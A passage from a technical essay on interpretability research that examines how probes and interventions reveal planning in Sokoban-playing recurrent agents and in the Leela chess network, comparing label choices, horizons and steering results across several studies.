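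They infer from a low probe score that the agent has no linear representation, and from this that it has no plan in that form. The second inference assumes that any list the agent uses is linear, which they acknowledge may be too restrictive. That assumption would have failed for disc colour in Othello-GPT. The experiment is evidence against a list of moves, numbered from the present, that a weighted sum of one layer's cell state can recover.

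### Why a linear probe cannot follow the arrows

An agent could have an accurate map of its route even if a probe cannot find its third move. Suppose an agent stands on a1 in a grid whose columns a to d run from west to east and whose rows run from south to north. It will move east, east, north, east, which takes it to b1, c1, c2 and d2. In the map, each of these squares has an arrow for the direction in which the agent arrives, so the arrow on c2 points north and the other three point east.

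To find the third move, a person would start at a1 and look for the adjacent square whose arrow leads away from a1, which is b1. From b1 the arrows lead to c1, and from c1 to c2, where the arrow points north. Each step depends on where the previous one ended. A linear probe can't follow the arrows this way because it gives each arrow a fixed weight, regardless of where the agent is or what the other arrows are, and adds up the weights.

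The next table compares this route with three others. The last five columns show the arrows on the map, and every other square is labeled "never".

| Start | Moves | Third move | b1 | c1 | c2 | d1 | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | east, east, north, east | north | east | east | north | never | east |
| b1 | east, east, north | north | never | east | never | east | north |
| a1 | east, east, east, north | east | east | east | never | east | north |
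| b1 | east, north, east | east | never | east | north | never | east |

Two of the four routes have north as their third move, and the other two have east. Both pairs contain the same starting squares and the same entries in each column. As with the disc colours in Othello, any weighted sum therefore has the same total for both pairs, so no linear probe can get all four routes right. If the four routes are equally common, each entry also occurs equally often with either answer, so a trained probe would perform at chance.

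Real routes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. If most of the arrows on a board point east, east is a reasonable guess for the third move, and a linear probe can predict it by counting arrows. This may partly explain why the probes for future actions did slightly better than the baseline.

Sometimes the map of labels doesn't determine the order of the agent's moves. Suppose there are boxes on c1 and b2, each with a free square behind it, and an agent on a1 is going to push both. It could go east, east, west, north, which pushes the box on c1 first, or east, north, south, east, which pushes the box on b2 first. Either way, it first arrives on b1 and c1 moving east and on b2 moving north, and it pushes the same boxes in the same directions. Both of Bush and colleagues' labels are therefore identical on every square, yet the third move is west in one case and south in the other. The labels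 record only the next event at each square, so they omit the second visit to b1. No probe could recover the third move from these two maps alone. An agent that had settled on an order would have to store it outside these maps.

Bush and colleagues also note that it will usually be unclear which planned path the agent will follow. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining a represented plan in terms of a probe that is given a possible future state and predicts only what the agent would do there.

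The agent doesn't use a weighted sum of its map to choose its actions either. A layer of ReLU units sits between the last grid-shaped layer and the choice of action, and it can combine the agent's position with nearby arrows in ways a linear probe can't. The agent also never needs to extract its third move in advance, because that move will be the next one by the time the agent has to make it.

### What else the comparison changed

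These two experiments differ in how much of the future one label covers, but they also differ in almost every other way, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of granularity.

| | Map | List |
|---|---|---|
| One label covers | one square | the whole board |
| Event | next arrival or push, however far ahead | action exactly 1 to 10 steps ahead |
| Probe reads | 32 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
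| Weights | 160 | 10,240 |
| Training labels | about 6.8 million | at most 106,600 for each step |
| Baseline reads | one square | the whole board |
| Score | macro F1 | accuracy |

The most basic difference is that the map's entries are indexed by location and the list's by time. An agent might store one label per square and also record exactly when it will reach each one, or store a single label for the whole board that refers to the next box push, whenever that happens. Neither experiment covers these combinations. The list is also more fragile, because one unexpected delay shifts every later entry but leaves most of the map's arrows unchanged.

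The single-square probes had far more training data per weight than the whole-layer probes. Every board position gives a single-square probe 64 examples, because the same weights apply to every square, for a total of over 40,000 examples per weight. The whole-layer probes had about ten, many of them from very similar successive positions in the same episode. Their baseline had only 448 inputs, so it had about 48 examples per weight. Overfitting would therefore lower the accuracy of the whole-layer probes on the activations more than that of the baseline, and might hide some of the information in the agent's activations. Bush and colleagues don't report how accuracy changed with the amount of data, so it is hard to tell how large this effect was.

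The stronger baseline also makes the list look worse relative to the map. Much of the 0.68 gap between the best probe for Box Push Direction and its baseline exists because one square contains little information, and the gap shrank to 0.42 with a 3 × 3 patch. A baseline that read the whole board would probably narrow it further. The scoring, however, makes the list look better. Bush and colleagues report that accuracy was usually higher than macro F1 for future actions, so scoring both experiments by macro F1 would make the list's results look even weaker.

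Exact future actions can be predicted accurately when the agent's plan is a list of moves, so a label for the next few actions can work very well for such an agent. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a predictor to name all of the next five actions in Sokoban, with no credit for a partly correct answer. One of their agents was MuZero, which tries out sequences of moves in a learned simulator and so produces ordered lists of moves by design. The predictor was right 40% of the time for MuZero when it received only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when it also received the sequence that MuZero had explored most.

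Chung and colleagues ran the same test on a DRC. Their predictor, a convolutional network with a three-layer transformer, was far more powerful than a linear probe, and it received the DRC's hidden states from every tick. It still performed only moderately better than the same predictor without the hidden states. They also saw a moderate gain for an agent of a type that shows no signs of planning, so the hidden states may help only because they are easier to learn from than the board itself. Their DRC had a tenth of the training of Bush and colleagues' agent, which limits the comparison. The result still makes it less likely that the hidden states contained an easily readable list that the linear probes missed.

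Chung and colleagues could easily predict a DRC's next five actions with another method. They trained a separate simulator of the game and let the agent play five steps in it. The resulting predictions were even better than those based on MuZero's plans. Much like a person following arrows, this method takes one move and then works out the next from the new position.

### Experiments that would separate the differences

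The most useful missing experiment is to train a whole-layer probe on a per-location label. A researcher could choose one square, such as d4, and train a probe with 10,240 weights to predict the direction of the next push from d4 using the entire layer. This probe would have the same inputs and number of weights as the probes for future actions, and about as many examples. It should succeed, since the single-square probes have already found this information. If it did, size and lack of data would be poor explanations for the weak results on the list of future actions. If it failed, those results would be much weaker evidence. Bush and colleagues' 7 × 7 patches partly test this, but their probes share weights across squares and so have far more examples to learn from.

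The opposite experiment keeps the small probe and changes the horizon. Each square's label would be the direction in which the agent arrives there on its third move, or "none" if it does not arrive on that move. This label would differ from Agent Approach Direction only in the event it describes. At most one square in 64 would be labeled with a direction, so the probe would have to be scored with macro F1.

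The results for the list already give some indication of how this would turn out. Let $z_s$ be 1 if the agent's third move takes it north onto square $s$, and 0 otherwise. The agent makes only one third move, so

$$\text{third move is north} = \sum_s z_s,$$

where a total of 1 means yes and 0 means no. This is a plain sum with no products. If the agent stored each $z_s$ cleanly at its own square, a linear probe that read the whole layer could add them up and predict the third move. The weak scores therefore suggest that the agent doesn't store exact timing square by square either, although noise could also be responsible, since small errors at 64 squares add up. On this reading, the comparison is better evidence against an agent that numbers its moves than against global labels in general.

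In the closest existing test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within the next five steps. The DRC's hidden states were no better for predicting this than the board alone. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agent may have ignored the blue paint because it had no effect on the reward. A label defined for every square would avoid this problem because the agent wouldn't need to notice anything unusual about the square.

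A further experiment would keep the numbered actions but shift the grid of activations so that the agent is always in the middle. The probe would no longer have to combine the agent's position with the arrows around it, so the next move should be much easier to read. If the agent has only a map, the benefit should shrink for later moves, because the probe would still have to follow the arrows from the centre. If accuracy stayed high at every step, that would suggest the agent stores timing, but relative to its own position.

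Interventions could also test for a list. Bush and colleagues changed the map but do not report trying to change a future action with the vectors from their whole-layer probes. A researcher could add the vector for "left in three steps" and check whether the agent goes left on its third move without changing its first two. If the probe's small advantage came only from counting arrows, adding the vector should change the route in several places or have no effect. A change to the third move alone would be strong evidence for a list, even if the probe's accuracy were low.

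## Which object and which event a per-location label records

Every push in Sokoban moves the agent and a box, and each leaves one square and arrives on another. Anyone defining a per-location label must choose which object and which event it records. Bush and colleagues chose the agent's arrivals and the boxes' departures, and tested several alternatives on the same network. Another team compared box and agent labels on a second DRC and steered it far better with the box labels. Bush and colleagues had more success steering with the agent's path, but the two teams tested their labels in very different ways.

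### One plan under eight labels

Suppose an agent stands on a2 in a three-by-three grid, with a1 again in the southwest corner. A box is on b2 and the goal square is c3. The agent moves east, which pushes the box to c2. To push the box north, the agent has to get below it, so it walks south to b1 and east to c1. It then moves north, which pushes the box onto c3 and leaves the agent on c2.

The table shows this plan under eight labels, before the first move. The three squares left out are "never" or "no" under every label.

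| Label | a2 | b1 | b2 | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | never | south | east | east | north | never |
| Agent Exit Direction | east | east | south | north | never | never |
| Box Push Direction | never | never | east | never | north | never |
| Box Approach Direction | never | never | never | never | east | north |
| Agent Approach | never | again | again | again | again | never |
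| Box Push | never | never | again | never | again | never |
| Next box to move | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Next goal square to fill | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

### Arrivals or departures

Agent Exit Direction and Box Approach Direction reverse the events that Bush and colleagues chose for their main labels. With probes that read a single square, macro F1 was moderately lower for Agent Exit Direction than for Agent Approach Direction, but only slightly lower for Box Approach Direction than for Box Push Direction.

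Bush and colleagues attribute the better labels' advantage to their match with how pushes work, since the agent pushes a box off a square by moving onto that square. In the example's first push, the agent moves from a2 to b2 and the box moves from b2 to c2. Agent Approach Direction and Box Push Direction both record this push on b2. The reversed labels record it on a2 and c2, which have a square between them. A DRC updates each square mainly from the squares around it, so representing both moves on the same square may be simpler.

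A researcher could test this explanation with a version of Sokoban in which the agent pulls boxes instead of pushing them. Each pull would move a box onto the square the agent was leaving. If the explanation is right, the reversed labels should do better in this version.

Turns may be part of the reason the choice mattered more for the agent than for the boxes, though the explanation doesn't address this difference. The arrival and departure directions differ only where a route turns, and the agent in the example turns on all three squares it passes through. Box routes probably turn less often, because the agent has to walk around a box before pushing it in a new direction.

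Arrival and departure labels describe mostly the same moves. When the agent leaves b1 to the east, it arrives on c1 moving east, so a linear probe that reads b1 and its neighbours could predict the departure from b1 using an arrival direction stored at c1. A low score on departure labels from a single-square probe may therefore mean only that the network stores the direction one square further along.

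Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar problem in the second DRC, where the activations don't line up exactly with the board. They tried every shift of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one that fit best. The same check would be useful before concluding that a network represents arrivals but not departures.

### Leaving out the direction

Agent Approach and Box Push have only two classes, AGAIN and NEVER. They should be easier to predict than the labels with directions, because a probe can correctly predict that the agent will arrive at a square even if it gets the direction wrong. Bush and colleagues found that the macro F1 was only mildly higher. They take this as evidence that the agent represents directions, not merely which squares it will visit. They suggest the small gain may come from cases where the agent will visit a square but what it will do there is still uncertain.

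Part of the gain may also come from the scoring. NEVER is the easiest class, and it makes up a fifth of the macro F1 with five classes but half with two. A five-class probe with an F1 of 0.98 for NEVER and 0.83 for each direction, which is close to the results for the agent's movements at layer 2, has a macro F1 of 0.86. A two-class probe with 0.98 for NEVER and 0.83 for AGAIN would have a macro F1 of about 0.91, even though it is no better on the harder class.

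Researchers have little reason to prefer the simpler label unless data are scarce. They can merge the four directions into AGAIN afterwards, but they can't recover the directions from a probe trained without them.

### Steering with box and agent labels

The second DRC comes from a 2024 study that shares several authors with Taufeeque and colleagues' paper. Like Bush and colleagues' agent, it has three layers and three ticks, but it trained for 2 billion steps, eight times as many. It also receives an image of the board instead of a symbol for each square's contents.

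The 2024 team trained linear probes for four per-location labels. Two give the direction a box or the agent will move. The other two mark the box the agent will move next and the goal square it will fill next.

| Label | F1 | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Next goal square | 54.3% | 4.6% |

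The team computed F1 on the pooled classes instead of averaging each class's F1, so these scores are not comparable with Bush and colleagues' macro F1.

The average causal effect measures how well a probe can be used to change the agent's behaviour. The researchers tested this on about 24,000 game positions from difficult levels in a standard collection. In each position, they used the probe's weights to edit the activations to represent something other than what the agent was about to do, such as a push in a different direction. Then they let the network continue and checked whether the agent did that instead.

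Averaging over all alternatives can make a label look worse than it is, because some alternatives may be impossible, such as pushing a box into a wall. The best-case figure counts a position as a success if the agent can be made to take at least one alternative action. This figure is 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions.

The two figures together also roughly indicate how flexible the steering is. The agent has four possible moves, so each position has three alternatives. If the average covers all three, then at positions where the edits work at all, edits to box directions work for about 1.8 of them (3 × 49.3 / 82.5), and edits to agent directions work for only about one (3 × 7.1 / 20.7).

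As in Bush and colleagues' experiments, a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well an edit will work. The next box is slightly easier to predict than the agent's directions, but editing it has even less effect. Box directions have both the highest F1 and the largest causal effect, but their lead is far larger in causal effect.

### Why the two teams' results differ

Bush and colleagues' interventions gave the opposite ranking. At every layer, edits to the agent's path worked more often than edits to a box's route. The two agents were trained differently, which could explain some of the discrepancy, but the tests also differed.

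| | Bush and colleagues | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | handcrafted, with a short and a long route | difficult levels from a standard collection |
| Edit | NEVER along the short route at every step, plus an arrow at the start of the long route | a different plan at one position |
| Success | agent solves the puzzle by the long route | agent takes the intended action |

The type of level probably matters most. In the puzzles that Bush and colleagues built to test the agent's path, the agent doesn't need to push any boxes on the way, so its own arrows are the natural place to store the chosen path. In ordinary levels, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, and the box arrows already determine where it must go.

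The 2024 team saw signs of this in their own network. They built a level with one box and two equally good paths. Without edits, the agent took three steps right, then turned back and went left. When the researchers edited the agent directions on the first step, it consistently followed the path they chose. In levels with many workable paths, agent directions had less influence and box directions worked better. The team concluded that the network prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. This conclusion rests on a few handmade levels, but it would explain both teams' results.

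The edits were also much stronger in Bush and colleagues' experiments, which blocked the short route at every step. This blocking mattered most for the agent's path, so they suggest that the agent plans that path largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER. A probe for the two-class label also has a vector for NEVER, and edits using that vector might have blocked the route just as well. The high success rates for the agent's path are therefore better evidence that the agent uses information about which squares it will visit than that it uses information about directions.

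Repeating an edit matters because the network keeps replanning. In a nearly empty level, the 2024 team edited the box directions for the first four steps, and the agent followed them. Once the edits stopped, it found a shorter route and switched to it. Bush and colleagues gave the agent a whole episode to respond to repeated edits, but counted a success only if it also finished the puzzle. The 2024 team checked only whether the agent took the intended action.

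Later work on the second DRC suggests that the 7.1% and 20.7% for agent directions understate the importance of the agent's path. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations that store the arrows, without using probes. By the best-case measure, this worked 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the agent. Editing both together raised the success rate only to 88.1%. They found that the earlier probes had also put weight on activations that merely correlate with the plan. This seems to have had little effect on the results for boxes, but it may explain much of the difference between 20.7% and 53.2% for the agent.

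Even 53.2% is probably too low for the positions where the agent's path matters. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent's arrows affect its behaviour only when it isn't pushing a box, but they didn't exclude the positions where it was. The network copies its box routes into the agent's arrows, then adds the walks between the agent and the boxes. Editing an agent arrow during a push therefore changes the copy but leaves the original box route in place.

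### A quantity that needs the whole board

Some quantities don't belong to any particular square. One is the value estimate the second DRC produces, which is its prediction of the reward it will collect during the rest of the episode. The 2024 team trained probes to predict this estimate and scored them with $R^2$, the share of the estimate's variation that the probe's predictions explain. Probes that read the whole board reached 97.7% to 99.7%, depending on the layer, while probes that read a single square reached 41.0% to 79.2%.

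The team thinks the whole-board probes are indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so the count almost determines the value. If the network stores at each square whether the agent will step there again, a linear probe that reads the whole board can add up these entries. A single-square probe reads only one of them, although it may do better than that suggests because a DRC also sends a summary of the whole grid to every square.

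To check the explanation, the team averaged each activation over the board and trained probes on the averages. Averaging removes the squares' locations but preserves their number, and these probes still reached 95.2% to 99.5%. The team also looked for signs that the single-square probes were decoding the values of different plans at different squares, and found none. This is good evidence that the value estimate depends on totals over the board, but weaker evidence that the total is a count of squares, because averaging would preserve other totals too.

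### What box directions leave out

The 2024 team relied mainly on box directions, which they consider the most important part of a plan in Sokoban. They also point out that these directions are an incomplete plan, because they omit the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the route it will walk between them. In the example, Box Push Direction has arrows on b2 and c2, but nothing on b1 or c1 to show how the agent gets from the first push to the second.

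Agent directions also record the agent's walk, but they don't always determine the order of the pushes, since an agent can push two boxes in either order and leave both maps unchanged. The next-box label identifies only the first box. If the agent pushes each of four boxes to its goal square before starting another, there are 24 possible orders, and knowing the first box still leaves six. If it switches between boxes, there are many more.

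Box Push Direction records only the next push from each square, so it also misses a second box that will later cross the square in another direction. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network stores this later direction in separate activations and transfers it to the activations for imminent moves after the first box has passed. To probe for the later direction, a researcher would need another label that records the push after next from each square.

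### Choosing an object and an event

For a network that plays Sokoban, box directions are the best label to start with. They had the highest F1 and the largest causal effect in the 2024 comparison, and the boxes' positions determine whether the puzzle is solved. Agent directions are worth adding to study how the agent moves between boxes. Interventions on agent directions should be tested in positions where the agent is walking, with those results reported separately from results in positions where it is pushing.

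In another game, a researcher can make a reasonable first guess at the label by writing out a typical move, as in the table of eight labels, and finding the square where the most important changes coincide. That guess may not match what the network represents, so it is better to test both arrivals and departures than to assume one is right. Trying several labels takes little extra work because they can all come from the same recorded episodes, and single-square probes are quick to train. The researcher should choose the best label on one set of episodes and report its score on another, since the highest of eight scores is probably partly due to luck.

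## Chess: where to read a future move from

With box directions in Sokoban, a researcher reads each label at its own square without needing to know anything about the agent's plan. The chess probe in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the square where a player's present move will land and predicts the square where that player's next move will land. It found the right square in 92% of test positions, but in every test position the researchers already knew the best line of play and had checked that the network would find it.

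### How the network scores a move

The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied only the policy network, which gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. This network still plays strongly, and a slightly smaller version has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

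Like the Sokoban agents, Leela has separate activations for each square, with 768 numbers per square in each of its 15 layers. Its input describes pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, so Leela is given the relative frame that Othello-GPT had to learn.

To score a move from source square $s$ to destination square $t$, Leela uses only the final activations at those two squares. It converts the activations at $s$ into one list of numbers, $a_s$, and those at $t$ into another, $b_t$. The logit for the move is

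$$l_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot b_t.$$

Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores future moves on their source or destination squares. Leela's design doesn't require this, because it fixes only how the last layer represents the present move. Lin, Jin and colleagues later found that in a newer Leela network, the information behind a move gradually gathers on its source and destination squares (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). *Chessformer* (2026) describes another chess network with the same square-by-square layout, in which features for tactics such as forks and pins are most active on the squares involved. Both results make the guess more plausible, but neither tests it for a move two turns away.

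### Choosing positions with one clear line

Jenner and colleagues count every turn as a move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it there, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The destination of the first move is g6, and that of the third is h4.

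They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a published best line. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker chess network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in that line, while Leela gave at least 50% to each of them. The weaker network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. Without this last condition, the third move might depend on which reply the opponent chose, and no probe could predict it reliably. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

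They discarded the puzzles that Leela failed, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the best line in those positions. Leela might have been looking ahead along some other line, but that would be hard to show "without knowing what that line is".

These filters favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. Jenner and colleagues' results were generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles, so their averages probably overstate how much Leela looks ahead in quieter positions.

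### Interventions on the third move's square

Before training a probe, Jenner and colleagues tested their guess with interventions. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that turned the best move into a bad one. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board, a technique called activation patching.

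At layer 10, patching the third destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the first destination or the square that Jenner and colleagues had changed also had a large effect, as expected. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The guess was only half right, because source squares seemed to matter much less than destinations, and the researchers don't know why.

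One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece, such as the knight. In puzzles with longer lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases when the heads for the piece making the third move were blocked from reading that move's destination. This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about the third move to choose the first.

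### The two-step probe

The probe copies the formula that L12H12 uses to decide how strongly one square should draw on another. Its first step predicts the third destination, $t_3$, given the first, $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations at square $y$ after a given layer, $U$ and $V$ are $32 \times 768$ matrices, and $c$ is a constant. In the knight puzzle, the probe combines the activations at g6 with those at each of the 64 squares in turn, and it should give h4 the highest score.

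The second step predicts the source of the third move. It uses the same formula with its own matrices, but starts from the third move's destination, so given h4 it should predict d4. Jenner and colleagues trained this step on the true destination and tested it on the destination that the first step predicted.

This is called a bilinear probe. If we hold the activations at $t_1$ fixed, $U^\top V h_{t_1}$ is an ordinary weight vector, which the probe applies to every square. But the vector depends on those activations, so the probe multiplies activations at one square by activations at another, which a linear probe can't do. The bilinear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a linear probe could read the third move. The bilinear probe is also much larger than the single-square probes for Sokoban, with 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 weights in each step compared with 160.

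Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, while probes on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%. Guessing a square at random would be right less than 2% of the time, so the layout of the board must contain some information about the third move. But most of the probe's accuracy depends on what Leela has learned. The 92% measures how often the probe predicts the third move's destination square, not the whole move.

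A useful comparison would be a linear probe that isn't given the first move. It would score each square $y$ as $w \cdot h_y$, using the same 768 weights for every square, and predict the highest-scoring square as the third move's destination. If it did as well as the bilinear probe, Leela would be representing the third destination in a way that can be read without knowing the first move. If it did much worse, the third destination might be recognizable only in relation to the first.

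### Which line to label

Jenner and colleagues had to know the best line in order to choose the puzzles, find the square to patch, and train and score the probe. Once trained, the probe needs only the first destination, which they could take from Leela's output. In their puzzles, Leela's top move was always the correct one, so it made no difference whether the first destination came from Leela or from the published solution.

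When Leela chooses another move, the two sources disagree, and the researcher has to decide which line to use.

| Probe starts from | Label | A high score would show that Leela represents |
|---|---|---|
| correct first move | next move in the correct line | the solution, whether or not Leela plays it |
| Leela's first move | Leela's own next move | the continuation of the move it plays |
| Leela's first move | next move in the correct line | the solution, in a form readable from another line's square |

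The last combination is the easiest to use by accident. This happens when a researcher takes the first destination from Leela's output and the label from a puzzle database. A low score would be hard to interpret because the two squares belong to different lines.

Labelling Leela's own line takes more work. The researcher has to play Leela's first move, choose a reply for the opponent, and run Leela again on the new position. The reply could be the objectively best move or the one Leela would play from the opponent's side. The second seems closer to the reply Leela might have represented in the original position, but Leela evaluates the new position separately and may choose a move it had not represented earlier.

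When the network makes a mistake, the correct line may not even contain the move the probe is meant to predict. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind another check at 35.8%. The correct line ends with the checkmate, so it has no third move to predict, whereas the network's preferred line continues.

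### Several good lines

A probe that starts from the first destination has an advantage when Leela has several candidate moves, because a researcher can start it from each candidate's destination in turn. But it can't distinguish between two pieces moving to the same square, because it receives only the destination.

It also can't resolve uncertainty about the opponent's reply. If two replies are equally likely and call for third moves to different squares, even a perfect probe will match a single label only half the time. One solution is to label every possible destination with a probability. If $\pi$ is the probability that Leela gives a move in the position where it occurs, the label for square $y$ after first move $m_1$ is

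$$q(y \mid m_1) = \sum_{m_2} \pi(m_2 \mid m_1) \sum_{m_3 \text{ to } y} \pi(m_3 \mid m_1, m_2).$$

If Leela assigns 60% probability to one reply, which it would answer by moving to f7, and 40% to another, which it would answer by moving to h7, the label is 0.6 for f7 and 0.4 for h7. A softmax probe can train on these probabilities directly. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) compares pairs of game trajectories instead of labelling a single best line.

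*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela considers two lines at once, using interventions but no probes. Among about 4 million puzzles, Cruz found around 600 in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and was confident about how both lines would continue. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line separately.

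These results suggest that Leela represents both lines, but the evidence is limited. Each group of similar puzzles contained only 36 to 111 examples. The two first moves also share most of the probability, so weakening one nearly always strengthens the other. The patching results therefore show that the probability Leela gives a line's first move depends partly on that line's later square, but they don't show that Leela directly compares the two outcomes.

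### Looking further ahead

Cruz also extended the original experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The table lists Cruz's probe results separately from the intervention results.

| What Cruz tested | Probes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth move | readable, but less accurately than the third | effect ranges from strong to almost none, depending on the position |
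| Seventh move | only slightly better than on a random network | small effect in most types of position |
| Opponent's moves | readable with high accuracy | little direct effect |
| Two lines at once | not tested | later squares in both lines affect the choice |

Cruz suggests that Leela may still use information about the opponent's moves in ways that patching a single square doesn't capture. Jenner and colleagues also saw little effect from patching the second move's square, and point out that removing the opponent's best reply from consideration wouldn't make the player's first move look worse.

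The type of position mattered as well as the distance. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. For both the third and fifth moves, patching the square of that move had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move and the player then moved elsewhere. The effect was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the player captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. This ranking held only partly for the seventh move.

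L12H12 had more influence in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, had more influence in those that didn't. An average over all puzzles could therefore hide a mechanism that works in only one type of position.

The weak probe results for the seventh move may partly reflect the labels and the amount of data. To find enough seven-move puzzles, Cruz required only that Leela favour the first three moves of the published line, and dropped the condition that the opponent's reply be obvious. In some puzzles, the labelled seventh move might therefore differ from the one Leela represents. The dataset also had only about 2,200 of these puzzles, a tenth as many as the original dataset. Leela probably does represent distant moves less clearly, since the patching effects were also small, but we can't infer how quickly its look-ahead fades from the probe's accuracy alone.

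Loose labels may also explain why the fourth move, made by the opponent, was harder to predict than the fifth, made by the player. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly than its own. But the filters checked only that the opponent's first reply was obvious. If the opponent has two reasonable fourth moves and the player can answer both with the same move, the fifth move is easier to predict than the fourth even if Leela represents both sides' moves equally well.

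### When Leela finds the right move but plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first at a middle layer of Leela but not in the final output. They found them by applying Leela's output calculation to the activations after each layer, which shows what move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. Jenner and colleagues had assumed that there was no reason to look for the correct line in puzzles that Leela failed, and in these puzzles that assumption was wrong.

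In one forgotten puzzle, the correct move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability reaches 88% at layer 10 but falls to 12% in the output, where a safer rook move leads with 40%. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

A bilinear probe of the same kind, trained to predict the third move of the correct line, reached 79% on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Because Leela doesn't choose the correct first move in forgotten puzzles, the first move's destination came from the published solution. This gives the probe part of the answer, but the probes on random networks had the same information and still did much worse.

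The difference between 79% and 90% is weak evidence that Leela looks ahead less well in forgotten puzzles. Probes on random networks also scored lower on these puzzles, so the third move may simply be harder to predict from the board. The forgotten set is also just over a third the size of the solved set. Training the probe on solved puzzles and testing it on both kinds would be a better comparison, and would also show whether Leela stores the third move in the same format in both.

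Interventions confirm that the correct line still influences Leela in these puzzles. Using a patching test, Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could use for this experiment. They then tested the cases with look-ahead where the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut L12H12's connection from the third destination to the first, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections.

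Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final choice to a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and Leela's later layers increasingly favour moves that protect its king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Leela's training data doesn't seem to favour the safer move, since the search that produces the data gives the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits in these puzzles.

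The intervention supports their explanation, but it does more than restore solutions Leela had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the intervention also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles it hadn't solved at any layer, and to fail 129 it had previously solved. Making Leela more aggressive seems to help in many puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

A label from the correct line tests whether Leela represents the solution, while a label from Leela's own line tests whether it represents what it is going to do. If Jenner and colleagues had kept the forgotten puzzles and used only Leela's own moves as labels, they could have missed that Leela had found the solution. A researcher who took labels from the correct line and treated the probe's output as a forecast would be wrong about Leela's behaviour in every forgotten puzzle.

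The correct line is still related to Leela's behaviour, because Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The label is therefore what Leela would probably play if someone else made the first move for it. Their results don't extend to puzzles in which the correct move isn't ranked first at any layer.

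Sandmann and colleagues' probes covered only the correct line. A next experiment could train one bilinear probe on both lines, then start it from each first move in the same forgotten puzzle. In the rook example, the probe would start once from g4 and once from the safer move's destination, and predict how each line continues. The experiment should also start the probe from legal moves that Leela gives almost no probability at any layer. If the probe predicted the continuations of these moves equally well, it would probably be reading Leela's general knowledge of what follows a move, which would be poor evidence that Leela had considered playing them.

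## Fixed or variable horizons

A label can describe what happens a fixed number of steps ahead, or it can describe the next event of some kind, however far ahead that is. A fixed horizon keeps exact timing, so one unexpected delay can make the label wrong. A variable horizon tolerates delays but leaves out when the event will happen. Delays are a problem in Sokoban because the second DRC often walks in a circle at the start of a level. A probe with a variable horizon could still predict more than 90% of the DRC's box moves 50 steps in advance.

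### Four ways to look ahead

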